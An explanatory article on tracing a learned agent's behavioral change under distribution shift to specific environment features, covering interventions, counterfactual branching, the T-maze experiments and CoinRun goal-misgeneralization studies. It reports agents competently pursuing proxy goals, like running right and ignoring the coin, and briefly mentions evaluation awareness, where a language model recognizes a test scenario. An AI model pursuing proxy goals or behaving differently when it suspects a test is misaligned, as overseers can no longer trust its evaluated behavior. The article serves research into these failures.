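# Attributing a Learned Agent's Behavioral Shift to Specific Features of a New Environment

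## What it means to trace a change in behavior to the environment

In machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions. A learned agent follows a policy, a rule produced by training that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Developers train an agent in some situations and later run it in others. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it often changes how the agent behaves. Tracing such a change means finding out which feature of the new surroundings produced it. This is difficult because new surroundings usually differ from the old ones in more than one way.

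Davide Castelvecchi's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, in Scientific American, describes an early example. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee from camera images by recording how he drove. On each trip, the network took over after a few minutes of training. It drove well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. A bridge can differ from the road before it in its railings, surface, shadows and edges, and any of these might have caused the swerve. Pomerleau had to test the network extensively on different images before he found that it had been steering by the grass at the roadside.

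### Three questions in one

"Why did it swerve?" can mean three different things, and the answers need different evidence.

One question, about sensitivity, is which features the trained policy responds to. The answer depends only on the policy. Pomerleau's network might have responded to grass, lane markings and the brightness of the sky, whether or not any of them changed at the bridge.

Tracing a change in behavior to the environment means identifying which difference between the old environment and the new one produced it. A feature qualifies only if it changed and the policy responds to it. Suppose a driving network swerves on a bridge. Lane markings that continue unchanged from the road cannot explain the swerve, however much the network relies on them, and neither can the bridge's railings if the network ignores railings.

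The last question is why training made the policy respond to that feature. For the Humvee, the edge of the grass probably ran parallel to the road on the training drives, so steering by either worked equally well. Grass was a proxy, a feature that coincided with the intended one in training but not later. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a cleaner example. Suppose an agent trains in worlds where either friction varies and gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies and friction stays at 1. It encounters every value of each but never low friction together with low gravity, so it has no evidence that the two can change together.

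To test an explanation of origin, researchers usually have to train new agents on altered data, which takes far more compute than testing an existing agent. The cases that follow deal mostly with sensitivity and attribution.

### An environment as a list of features

To make attribution precise, we can describe an environment as a list of features c = (c₁, c₂, …, cₙ) plus a random seed. The features might be the color of a wall, the position of a coin or the price of a product. The seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, which determine whatever the experimenter leaves to chance.

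This follows the standard theory of contextual Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards, and the rules by which one state leads to another. The contextual version adds a context that stays fixed for a whole episode and selects one task from a family. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), the typical contexts are physical quantities such as friction or mass. The same split works for agents built on language models. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) treats the prompt, the agent's action, the environment's feedback, and the final report as variables inside the model, and the simulator's random seed as a variable outside it.

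The survey also counts a bare seed as a context, but a seed does not control features individually. In Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels are generated by a program, the seed alone determines the level, so a new seed changes the layout, enemies and scenery together. An experimenter who controls only the seed can compare familiar levels with unfamiliar ones, but cannot measure the effect of any single feature without labeling the levels or working with the generator's code. Setting a feature to a chosen value often takes more work than reading its existing value.

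Where the features are under control, the effect of feature i is:

effectᵢ = E[B | do(cᵢ = new), rest old] − E[B | do(cᵢ = old), rest old]

B is a measured behavior, and E is the average over seeds and any randomness in the policy. The notation do(cᵢ = new) means that the experimenter sets the feature cᵢ to its new value instead of waiting for a case where it happens to have that value. The policy stays frozen throughout.

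Boustati, Chockler and McNamee (2021), in *Transfer learning with causal counterfactual reasoning in Decision Transformers*, use nearly the same formula, with total reward as B. Their agent learned to cross a grid with one arrangement of six obstacles, and on 1,000 new arrangements it reached the goal less than 30% of the time. For another set of altered arrangements, they calculated how much the expected reward in each differed from the expected reward in the original. Because they treat the whole arrangement as a single feature, the result ranks arrangements by how much they lower the agent's expected reward but does not identify which obstacle is responsible. The formula can attribute a change only to features that someone has listed separately.

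A feature must also be defined precisely enough to have a definite effect. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses total cholesterol, which combines a component that protects against heart disease with one that promotes it. Two patients can have the same total and very different risks, so "the effect of total cholesterol" has no definite value. "Visual clutter" or "a more realistic scenario" can likewise combine features that affect an agent's behavior differently, leaving the overall effect undefined.

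### Choosing the behavior

Reward is often a poor choice for the behavioral measure B, though it is the usual one because every training setup already records it. An agent can take a different path through a maze and collect the same reward. If the new environment assigns rewards differently, the total reward can change even when the agent takes exactly the same actions.

An average return can also hide how an agent's performance changes during a shift. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein et al., 2024) describes three hypothetical agents that all average a return of 10 under a steadily worsening shift. One never declines, while another starts highest and finishes lowest.

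Floor effects can also hide a feature's influence. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes results from earlier benchmarks in which a policy called VRL3 succeeded about 90% of the time at simulated manipulation tasks. Its success fell to zero after either an easy or a hard change of colors. Someone who compared only the easy and hard versions would measure no effect of color, even though changing the colors had made the policy fail.

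So B should be the behavior the question is about. That may be a choice (whether the agent went left), a path (which cells it crossed) or the rate of some act (how often it bought the higher-rated product). B should be reward when the question is about performance.

### Why watching is not enough

Recording an agent in many environments and looking for the features that accompany the change can give the wrong answer, because features also accompany each other. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an invented clinic where such a correlation makes the worse treatment look better. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of the patients and treatment 1 to everybody else. Treatment 0 is better, but only younger patients recover on either treatment. With one choice of the example's free parameter, none of the patients on treatment 0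 recover and 25% of those on treatment 1 do. If everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everyone received treatment 1.

In the clinic, someone who has recorded the patients' ages, and who has some old and some young patients on each treatment, can correct for age with the adjustment formula. The formula doesn't help when two features always occur together. If every road with grass lacks railings and every road without grass has them, the records contain no road with both and none with neither, and more driving on the same roads won't change that. To separate the effect of grass from the effect of railings, someone has to build a road that has both features or neither.

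Bareinboim and colleagues place these problems on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what tends to occur together, and doing covers what would happen if someone set a feature. Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as whether this Humvee would have stayed on course, on this approach, if the bridge had had grass along it.

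### The vocabulary of intervention

An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value from outside the system, as when the experimenter puts the coin in the top left corner. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, give three conditions for a clean intervention: it has no cause within the system, it directly affects only its target, and while in force it overrides whatever normally determines the target.

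Many distribution shifts fit this description. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) includes moved objects, noisy or masked inputs and altered dynamics among them. A shift that adds a variable fits less well. If a shopping site gains a chat window, the window's color has no old value to put into the formula. An experimenter can use "chat window present" as the feature, but this combines everything about the window into one feature.

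An ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralizes a feature: paint the grass gray.

A counterfactual environment is a copy that differs from the original only in chosen features, such as the same maze with the cheese in another corner. For language agents, which act through text, tools or a browser, *Vision* (2026) defines a valid counterfactual as the smallest edit that preserves the meaning of the task and leaves the environment able to run. Rewording a tool's description might qualify, but deleting a tool that the task needs would not.

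A fat-hand intervention changes something relevant besides its target. For example, knocking out a wall to widen a corridor also opens a shortcut. In Dong's example, if one trial reduces obesity through exercise and another through diet, mortality may differ between them because exercise also affects mortality by other routes. Dong argues that this does not disqualify obesity as a cause, since a researcher who can measure the side effect separately can subtract it. The same defense applies to environments, but the experimenter has to think of the side effect first. A gray verge is itself new to the agent, and an edit that makes a scenario look artificial may lead a language model to identify the scenario as a likely test, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

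Matched seeds give the runs being compared identical random choices, so the same enemies appear at the same moments whether or not the coin has been moved. In medicine, nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient at the same time. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an experimenter can do the equivalent in a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, where the undisturbed run shows what the disturbed run would have been without the change. This makes it possible to answer the "imagining" questions. Matching the seeds also removes noise, because luck common to both runs cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

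The match can break if a program draws all its random numbers from one stream, because an edit that uses one extra draw changes every draw after it. Language models can break the match in another way. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that models running on a provider's shared servers can give different outputs to the same input even with random sampling turned off, although a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed replays exactly.

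Main effects and interactions are easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a delivery robot moves from a bright building with dry floors to a dim one with wet floors, and its rate of collisions goes from 5% to 80%. Testing all four combinations gives these invented figures:

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 5% | 10% |
| Dim | 10% | 80% |

The formula above, which changes one feature and leaves the rest old, attributes 5 points to dimness and 5 to wetness, so 65 of the 75 points are unexplained. Starting from the new building instead, restoring the light recovers 70 points and so does drying the floor. These add up to 140 points, more than the 75-point change. The main effect of dimness is its average effect over both floors, (5 + 70) / 2 = 37.5 points, and the main effect of wetness is the same. The interaction is the extent to which one feature's effect depends on the other.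 Dimness causes a 70-point drop on a wet floor and a 5-point drop on a dry one, so the interaction is 65 points.

Shah shows the same problem for steps in a language agent's run. When a failure requires two bad steps, testing each step alone makes both look fully responsible or both look irrelevant, depending on how the tester treats the other one. Shapley values, a method for dividing credit, extend the even split in the robot example to more than two causes. But no division of credit replaces the plain description that this robot collides when it is dark and the floor is wet.

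### Where the change can lie

Knowing where environments can differ makes it easier to list candidate features. Wibowo and colleagues identify the possible differences by breaking a single step of interaction into the parts that generate it, four of which belong to the environment.

| Component | What differs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | The scene when an episode begins | Table color, road layout, weather |
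| Dynamics | What follows from the same state and action | Moving lights, a robot arm with different joints |
| Rewards | The payoff for the same event | Noise in the reward signal |
| Observations | What the agent receives from the same state | Camera angle, field of view, sensor noise |

Some changes are classified in surprising ways. Repainting a table counts as changing the starting state because it alters the scene itself, whereas tilting the camera counts as changing the observation of the same scene. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a constant rule involve no shift, however different each moment looks, but replacing that rule with random moves shifts the dynamics.

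The fifth part is the policy's implementation, meaning the numerical precision or hardware the network runs on. It lies outside the environment and is worth ruling out first, because an agent compressed before deployment may behave differently due to the compression rather than the new environment.

A new reward rule changes the score of an agent with a frozen policy, but it cannot change the agent's actions unless some sign of the reward enters its observations. In the reward experiment that Wibowo and colleagues report, the noise was therefore present during training. The experiment compares differently trained policies, so its results bear on how the behavior originated.

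The components matter because policies that perform about equally well in the original environment can be sensitive to different changes. In the manipulation tasks mentioned above, two training methods called PIE-G and SGQN produced policies with success rates of about 86% and 89% under the original conditions. After a hard change of colors, PIE-G fell to 60% and SGQN to 32%. After a hard change of camera view, SGQN did better, with 51% to PIE-G's 16%. These results establish that sensitivity to a change depends on the agent, but not that cameras matter more than colors, because the benchmark's "hard" has no common scale across kinds of change.

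Wibowo and colleagues classify shifts whose source the experimenter already knows. Inferring an unknown source from behavior is still an open problem, and they give a small example of why. An agent starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the true side. Later, it starts on the left 30% of the time, and its camera is mirrored. The starting probabilities and the camera have both changed, but the agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so its observations don't show either change until it moves.

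### Four designs

Researchers have four main ways of finding the responsible feature, and they often combine them.

Researchers can change one feature at a time and hold the rest fixed. This applies the effect formula directly, and the result is easy to interpret. But it requires a separate comparison for every feature and, as in the robot example, it can miss causes that act only in combination.

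Experimenters can change many features at random, drawing each one independently of the others. Every run then provides information about every feature, and averaging across runs gives the main effects and, with enough runs, the interactions. For the related task of working out which of N variables cause which others, Eberhardt and Scheines calculated that randomizing one variable per experiment can take N − 1 experiments, while randomizing several at once takes at most log₂(N) + 1. With 16 variables, that is 15 experiments versus 5. These figures ignore sampling noise, so they count distinct setups rather than runs.

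When features are hard to set but easy to measure, researchers can record them across many environments and fit a statistical model that predicts the behavior. This suits generated levels, which can number in the thousands and vary in ways nobody chose. As with other observational methods, if two measurements rise and fall together, the model may assign the effect to either one, and the experimenter needs an intervention to decide between them.

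Finally, researchers can look inside the network for signals that accompany a feature, such as a group of units that become active when grass is in view. Finding such a signal shows that the network detects grass, but not that it uses grass to steer. To test this, researchers change the signal while keeping the road the same, and check whether the steering changes.

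## A T-maze agent that followed the floor instead of the reward

Changing one feature at a time is easiest to follow in a world with few features. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small neural networks to move around grid worlds, then worked out what the networks were responding to. Their first world is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts at the foot, walks three cells to the junction and turns left or right. A reward lies at one end of the crossbar, grass or sand covers the floor, and the agent observes the whole maze at every step.

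In agent A's training mazes, the reward was always on the left when the floor was grass and on the right when it was sand. (The paper's text gives the opposite pairing, but its results table and the released code use this one.) Agent A therefore trained on two of the four possible mazes, while agent B trained on all four.

The researchers estimated the agents' success rates from 1,000 rollouts, or complete runs. Before they changed anything, both agents reached the reward almost every time. When they set the reward's side independently of the floor, agent B still reached the reward 99.6% of the time, but agent A did so only about half the time.

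Agent A's score is harder to interpret. The table shows where two simple policies would go in each maze.

| Floor | Reward | Policy that follows the floor | Policy that follows the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | Left | Left | Left |
| Sand | Right | Right | Right |
| Grass | Right | Left | Right |
| Sand | Left | Right | Left |

An agent that follows the floor reaches the reward in the first two mazes and misses it in the last two, so its average success rate is half, the same as that of an agent that turns at random in every maze. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the floor without moving the reward. Agent A went to the side that the floor had marked in training, while agent B's choice did not depend on the floor.

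Agent A probably had time to correct its mistakes, too. In *agent_debugger*, Google DeepMind's code for these experiments, a run in agent A's maze ends only at the reward or after 14 moves. Walking to the wrong end and then back to the reward takes nine moves. If the original runs used the same settings, agent A could have turned around and reached the reward, but it usually didn't.

A and B trained on different mazes, so comparing them also gives some evidence about how the behavior originated. But the code comes with only one trained network of each kind. This is enough to show that training on matched mazes can produce a floor-follower, but not how often it does.

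### The adjustment formula

The difference between watching the agents and moving the reward can be written as a formula. Let F be the floor, R the reward's side and T the side where the agent ends up. In agent A's training mazes, a hidden variable W, the type of world, determines both F and R. The agent's choice can depend on either. The probability of any particular combination is then:

P(w, f, r, t) = P(w) × P(f | w) × P(r | w) × P(t | f, r)

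The first three factors describe how the program builds a maze, and the last describes the agent. Someone who watches only the runs with the reward on the left sees this:

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f | R = left)

The sum has one term for each of the two floors. Each term is how often the agent goes left on that floor when the reward is on the left, multiplied by how common that floor is among mazes with the reward on the left.

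When an experimenter puts the reward on the left, the type of world no longer determines the reward's side, so the factor P(r | w) drops out and everything else stays as it was. Pearl calls this step surgery, because it amounts to cutting the arrow that points into the variable, as *Causality, mediation and time* explains. Summing what remains over the types of world gives the adjustment formula:

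P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) × P(F = f)

Only the last term has changed. It now weights each floor by how common that floor is overall, instead of how common it is when the reward is on the left. For an agent that always follows the floor, the first term is 1 on grass and 0 on sand. In the matched mazes, the floor is always grass when the reward is on the left, so the watcher's formula gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Half of all mazes have grass, so the adjustment formula gives 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½. For an agent that always follows the reward, the first term is 1 on both floors, so both formulas give 1.

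Averaging over the floor is legitimate because the floor meets both conditions of the back-door criterion, a general rule given in *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*. First, the variables in the average must block every indirect route that leads back from the cause under study and then forward to the outcome. Here that route runs from the reward's side back to the type of world, then forward through the floor to the agent's choice. Second, none of the variables may be an effect of the cause. The agent's position halfway through the run would fail this second condition, since the reward may influence it, and averaging over it could hide part of the reward's effect.

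In agent A's training mazes, though, sand never occurs with the reward on the left, so Delétang and colleagues had to build that maze to apply the formula. The same gap exists in another of their worlds, where a door may block the way to the reward and the agent can fetch a key. One network trained only with the door closed, so its success rate given an open door is undefined in Google DeepMind's code, which divides by a count of zero. The researchers instead opened the door themselves and counted how often the agent still fetched the key.

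*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a more general limit for agents that choose whatever they expect to work best. In its example, a medical AI has correctly learned the effects of two treatments, which also depend on blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has done. If another drug then holds blood pressure at a fixed value, the first treatment is better under one model and the second is better under the other.

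Past behavior can still narrow the possibilities. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's expected advantage for one treatment over the other must lie between −0.4 and 0.8. The observer cannot rule out either choice because that range includes both negative and positive values. The range is narrower when the new situation was common in training and wider when it was rare. Agent A has the widest possible range because mismatched mazes never occurred in its training.

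### Rewinding and branching an episode

To make such comparisons routine, the researchers built a simulator that saves the state of the maze and the agent at every step. The agent's state consists of the network's short-term memory and the seed for its next random choice. A user can reload any saved step, change one thing and let the run continue. The original run and the new branch share the same past, so any later difference between them comes from the edit. After an edit to the maze, the program redraws the agent's observation so that the network's next input includes the change.

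In Google DeepMind's code, the experimenter prepares 100 starting points with different seeds and applies every edit to the same 100. The agent and the maze have separate seeds, so an edit to the maze doesn't change the agent's later random draws.

A researcher can also branch a run by forcing the agent's next moves. Delétang and colleagues did this to find out how an agent carries information from one place to another. In their T-maze variant, the grass or sand is on a single cell behind the start. The agent observes only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, so it loses sight of the cue after one step forward. Both networks they tested usually finished on the correct side, even though only one had a short-term memory.

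Because the corridor is three cells wide, an agent can finish on the correct side without memory by moving toward one wall or the other, depending on the cue, while the cue is still in view and then following that wall. An agent with memory might follow the same wall, so the path alone does not show which method an agent uses. The researchers let each run continue for three steps and then forced two sideways moves, enough to cross the corridor. The agent with memory still finished on the correct side. The other agent's rate of correct finishes fell to 10.7% when it was pushed one way and 0.4% when it was pushed the other. It had been storing the cue in its position, and the push moved it to the position that stood for the opposite cue.

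This difference matters for predicting how the agents will behave in a new environment. In a corridor one cell wide, the second agent would have nowhere to store the cue, so its choices should fail even though the floor, the reward and the rule connecting them are unchanged. The first agent would not have this problem. Testing only the cue's color would have shown both agents to be equally sensitive to it.

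Forcing moves can also show which of two agents responds to the other. In a scripted example, a red and a blue agent each go left or right. One leads and chooses at random. The other copies it nine times in ten and otherwise chooses at random. If both go left, either could be the leader. But when the experimenter forces red to go right, blue goes left 50% of the time if blue leads and 5% of the time if red leads. If blue does go left, and each agent was equally likely to be the leader beforehand, the probability that blue leads is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.05), or 91%.

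Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, used similar branching to help people predict how an agent would behave in unfamiliar places. They paused a run, let a second policy steer the agent somewhere new, and then handed control back. Steering the agent there, rather than placing it there, guarantees that it could have reached the spot. In their user study, on one of two prediction tasks, people who watched these continuations did better than people who watched other kinds of clips. The method shows what an agent does in a new place, but viewers must work out for themselves which feature of the place is responsible.

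### Moving the reward around a room

An agent can also succeed in familiar conditions despite a gap in what it has learned. Delétang and colleagues trained one agent in a square room with the reward anywhere, and another with the reward only in the southern quadrant. They then moved the reward to each quadrant in turn. The agent trained on the south collected the reward 98.6% of the time in the southern quadrant, but only 71.1%, 50.7% and 23.0% in the other three quadrants.

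Even these lower figures may overstate how well the agent seeks the reward. In Google DeepMind's code, the agent always starts in the northern quadrant, diagonally opposite the place where it learned to find the reward. An agent that ignored the reward and headed south would pick up some rewards by accident on the way. Counting how often the agent ended up in the south, wherever the reward was, would distinguish this from a real but unreliable search for the reward.

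The starting position also complicates the comparison between the two agents, because the one trained on the whole room starts anywhere. The southern agent's starting positions are the same each time, so its differences between quadrants come from moving the reward. But moving the reward changes both its distance and its direction from the agent, and the success rates do not show which of these matters.

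### What would have happened in one episode

The experiments so far concern averages over many runs. Delétang and colleagues also studied single episodes, using two rooms that each contain a red and a green reward. A gate closes one of the rooms. Half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, but an observer can't see which color an agent prefers. They asked whether an agent that took the red reward when the left room was open would also have taken red if the right room had been open instead.

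With a saved starting point, the researcher can reload it, move the gate and run the same agent again. Most live services offer no way to do this, and then the answer has to come from a causal model. The first step is to use what happened to update beliefs about what nobody could observe. An agent that prefers red takes red 99.6% of the time and one that prefers green takes it 0.4% of the time, so after seeing it take red, the probability that it prefers red rises from 50% to 99.6%. The researcher then changes the gate in the model, leaves the agent's preference alone, and predicts what it would do:

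0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

The first product covers an agent that prefers red and takes it again, and the second covers one that prefers green and takes red by mistake both times. Without the evidence from the episode, the prediction for an agent facing an open right room would be only 50%.

The result depends on how common each type of agent was initially. If only one agent in 100 preferred red, seeing an agent take red would raise the probability that it preferred red to about 72%, and the answer would fall from 99.2% to about 71%. The result also depends on the assumption that only preference carries over. If some agents preferred red only in the left room, the same observation would support a different answer, and watching the left room longer would not reveal the error.

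### Ruling out a cause and finding one

Delétang and colleagues point out that ruling out the intended feature as the cause is easier than finding the actual cause. In the T-maze, moving the reward separates it from the floor and from everything else that accompanied it in training, including features nobody has thought of. So when agent A stopped reaching the reward reliably, the researchers could conclude that it was not simply following the reward, even without a list of alternatives.

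Identifying the floor required such a list. Someone had to suspect the floor, be able to change it, and be confident that nothing else changed with it. The researchers could do this in the maze because they had written the program, and only the floor and the reward's side differed between its two types of world.

Even here, "the floor" is several cells, and the agent may use only some of them. In Google DeepMind's code, the floor edit replaces five cells and skips the two ends of the crossbar. One end holds the reward, but in agent A's maze the other keeps its old surface. If agent A had relied only on that cell, the edit would have left the cause of its behavior unchanged, and the floor would have seemed not to matter.

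The maze has so few cells that an experimenter can find that kind of mistake by changing them one by one. In a richer world, such as the video game CoinRun, moving the coin can still show that an agent isn't pursuing it, but the walls, enemies and scenery add many more possibilities for what it is pursuing instead.

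## Procgen agents trained on coins and colored lines

CoinRun first appeared in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and is now one of 16 video games in Procgen, which researchers use to test how well agents play levels they have never seen. The agent receives only the screen's pixels. It starts at the left end of a level and has to get past lava, saws and monsters to reach a coin at the right end.

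Because the seed fixes the level, an experimenter can build the same level twice, move only the coin, and repeat the comparison across thousands of layouts. Training on many levels also makes it unlikely that the agent has memorized a sequence of moves. In a 2020 experiment, CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of unseen levels, while agents trained on 100,000 completed about 99%. An agent trained on that many levels must have learned something that works across layouts, which the experimenter then has to identify.

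Procgen offers few controls. It has an easy and a hard mode, and *ARROW* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a series of tasks, lists five switches that change CoinRun's graphics or camera. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) describes the rest of the process as a black box and introduces a version of the suite that exposes more than 200 settings, such as how fast a character moves or how much of the level is visible. An experimenter can choose these settings before an episode, or let them vary and read their values, which suits the statistical approach. But some settings cannot change alone. For example, adding sections to a level usually makes it longer and adds obstacles.

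### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues modified the games themselves for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which predates C-Procgen. They trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin on the way.

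A drop in reward alone could not have shown that the agent was pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent that dies at the first obstacle also misses the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore distinguished capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, from goal misgeneralization, in which it competently pursues something other than the intended goal. In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization means that the agent misses the coin but still reaches the end of the level.

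They also proposed a definition that does not depend on the game. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over "devices" d, which are fixed rules for reacting to whatever is directly ahead. The weight η is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

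The researchers tried this calculation on scripted paths through a small grid world. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old location, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent produced it. For a path that wandered at random after the starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. But the calculation requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so in CoinRun the researchers based the classification on where the agent ended up.

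### The invisible coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. This ablation removes the coin's appearance but leaves its position unchanged.

Even agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level reached the end without it less often than this baseline predicts, so they were not wholly indifferent to the coin. They were not necessarily pursuing it, since seeing a coin in an odd place might also change when an agent jumps. An agent that died more often when it could see the coin would also reach the end less often, so the share of coins collected is a cleaner measure of attraction.

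In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected 59.13% of them. A baseline script that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down collected 55.50%. With so many levels, chance cannot explain the gap of 3.63 points. But the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it may have collected more coins because it survived long enough to pass more of them. Comparing the same network's performance with visible and invisible coins avoids this problem, because its skill at surviving is the same in both cases.

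Measuring capability also requires a baseline. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) ran a policy that pressed buttons at random on unseen CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place. The policy averaged 3.28 points, and a coin is worth 10, so it completed about a third of the levels.

Keshari then compared two ways of choosing actions from the probabilities that trained networks assign to them. Sampling actions according to these probabilities gave an average of 5.72 points, while always taking the most probable action gave 3.57, which was statistically indistinguishable from random play. These agents had trained for only 8 million steps, compared with 200 million for those of Langosco and colleagues, and a fully trained agent would probably show a smaller difference. But a comparison between an old environment and a new one has to use the same method in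 both, because the effect of changing methods may look like an effect of the environment.

### Moving right or going to the wall

If the agent isn't pursuing the coin, it might be trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, or it might just be moving right. In an ordinary level, both would take it to the wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished them by making the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

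The researchers got a different result when they examined the network's other output. These agents use an actor-critic design, in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor, but the critic doesn't choose actions when the agent runs. In an episode the researchers present as typical, the estimate peaked just before the agent touched the wall and fell after the agent had passed through it. In a separate comparison of 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

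So the actor was moving right, while the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall. Someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was the wall and predicted the wrong behavior once the wall became permeable.

In a study of the internals of another CoinRun network, also from 2020, the coin seemed to raise the network's value estimate in ordinary levels. But when the team that had moved the coins ran the same network in their altered levels, it too ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

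That study also used invisible objects to check an edit to a network. The researchers changed the network's weights to make it blind to saws. Over 10,000 levels, the share it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures due to monsters hardly changed, so the edit had mainly affected how the network dealt with saws, as intended. When the researchers instead left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, saws caused failure in 32.20% of levels. The edited network must therefore still have had some other way of detecting them.

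### Finding the step that mattered

A change in the environment may affect only a few moments of an episode. Li, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap*, look for those moments. They record a run in an altered game, switch chosen steps back to the original game's rules, and measure how the total reward changes. They then use Shapley values to divide the lost reward among the steps.

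A long run has too many combinations of steps to try them all, so their program first tests large blocks of steps. It discards blocks that make no difference, splits the others and repeats. This works if only a few steps matter and their effects don't cancel out. The method also requires a copy of the original game that can start from any point in the recorded run.

Li and colleagues tested the method on two altered versions of CoinRun. In one, a gust of wind sometimes pushed the character left during a jump. In the other, a coin sometimes subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10, although the screen looked the same. In both versions, the method found the steps responsible for the whole loss in runs of up to 1,000 steps, using between 28 and 276 simulated continuations. In the version with the altered coin, the loss came only from the changed scoring, not from any change in how the agent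 responded to the screen.

The result is a list of moments and doesn't identify which feature caused the shift. The researchers knew the feature because they had changed only one thing in each version. If they had added wind and darkness together, switching a step back to the original rules would have removed both, and the credit for that step would have covered both.

### Changing the training levels

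Langosco and colleagues also investigated where the habit of running right came from, which required training new agents. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels ignored it much less often, and more randomization lowered the rate further.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, reports a replication in which the training coins could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level. The resulting agent collected coins wherever they were, including far to the left of any coin it had trained on. Training only had to make running to the end work less well than going to the coin, and did not have to cover every coin position.

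Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 point in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the average score is within ε of the best possible, this agent meets that standard whenever α is no larger than ε.

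The theorem shows that this can happen but does not guarantee it. In three grid worlds, the researchers varied α and trained agents on randomly sampled levels. In two of the worlds, agents followed the proxy until about 10% of the levels separated it from the goal. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own:

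regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, V is the expected score, and π′ is any policy the agent could have. Choosing levels by regret works better than choosing those with the lowest scores, because a level that no policy can complete has a low score but no regret. An agent that follows the proxy has high regret on levels where the proxy leads it away from the goal, so training returns to those levels.

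In theory, a policy that comes within ε of minimizing its worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best possible score after any shift among the levels considered. This version of the result assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. In practice, the regret-based methods did well in one grid world when only 1% of levels separated the proxy from the goal, while random sampling needed about 10%. They failed when such levels were so rare that the program hardly ever found them. In a more complex world with keys and chests, one version did worse than random sampling because it underestimated the best possible score. A version that also edits levels could succeed even when none of the original levels separated the proxy from the goal, provided its edits could create some that did.

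This kind of search could also help with attribution, since it finds revealing levels without anyone having to guess the proxy. However, it requires a correct reward in those levels. High regret alone also does not identify the responsible feature, so someone still has to compare the levels and test what they have in common.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen's Maze game to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then made it choose between two features of that goal by replacing the line with a yellow gem, which kept the color, and a red line, which kept the shape. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. They interpreted this as generalizing by color instead of shape.

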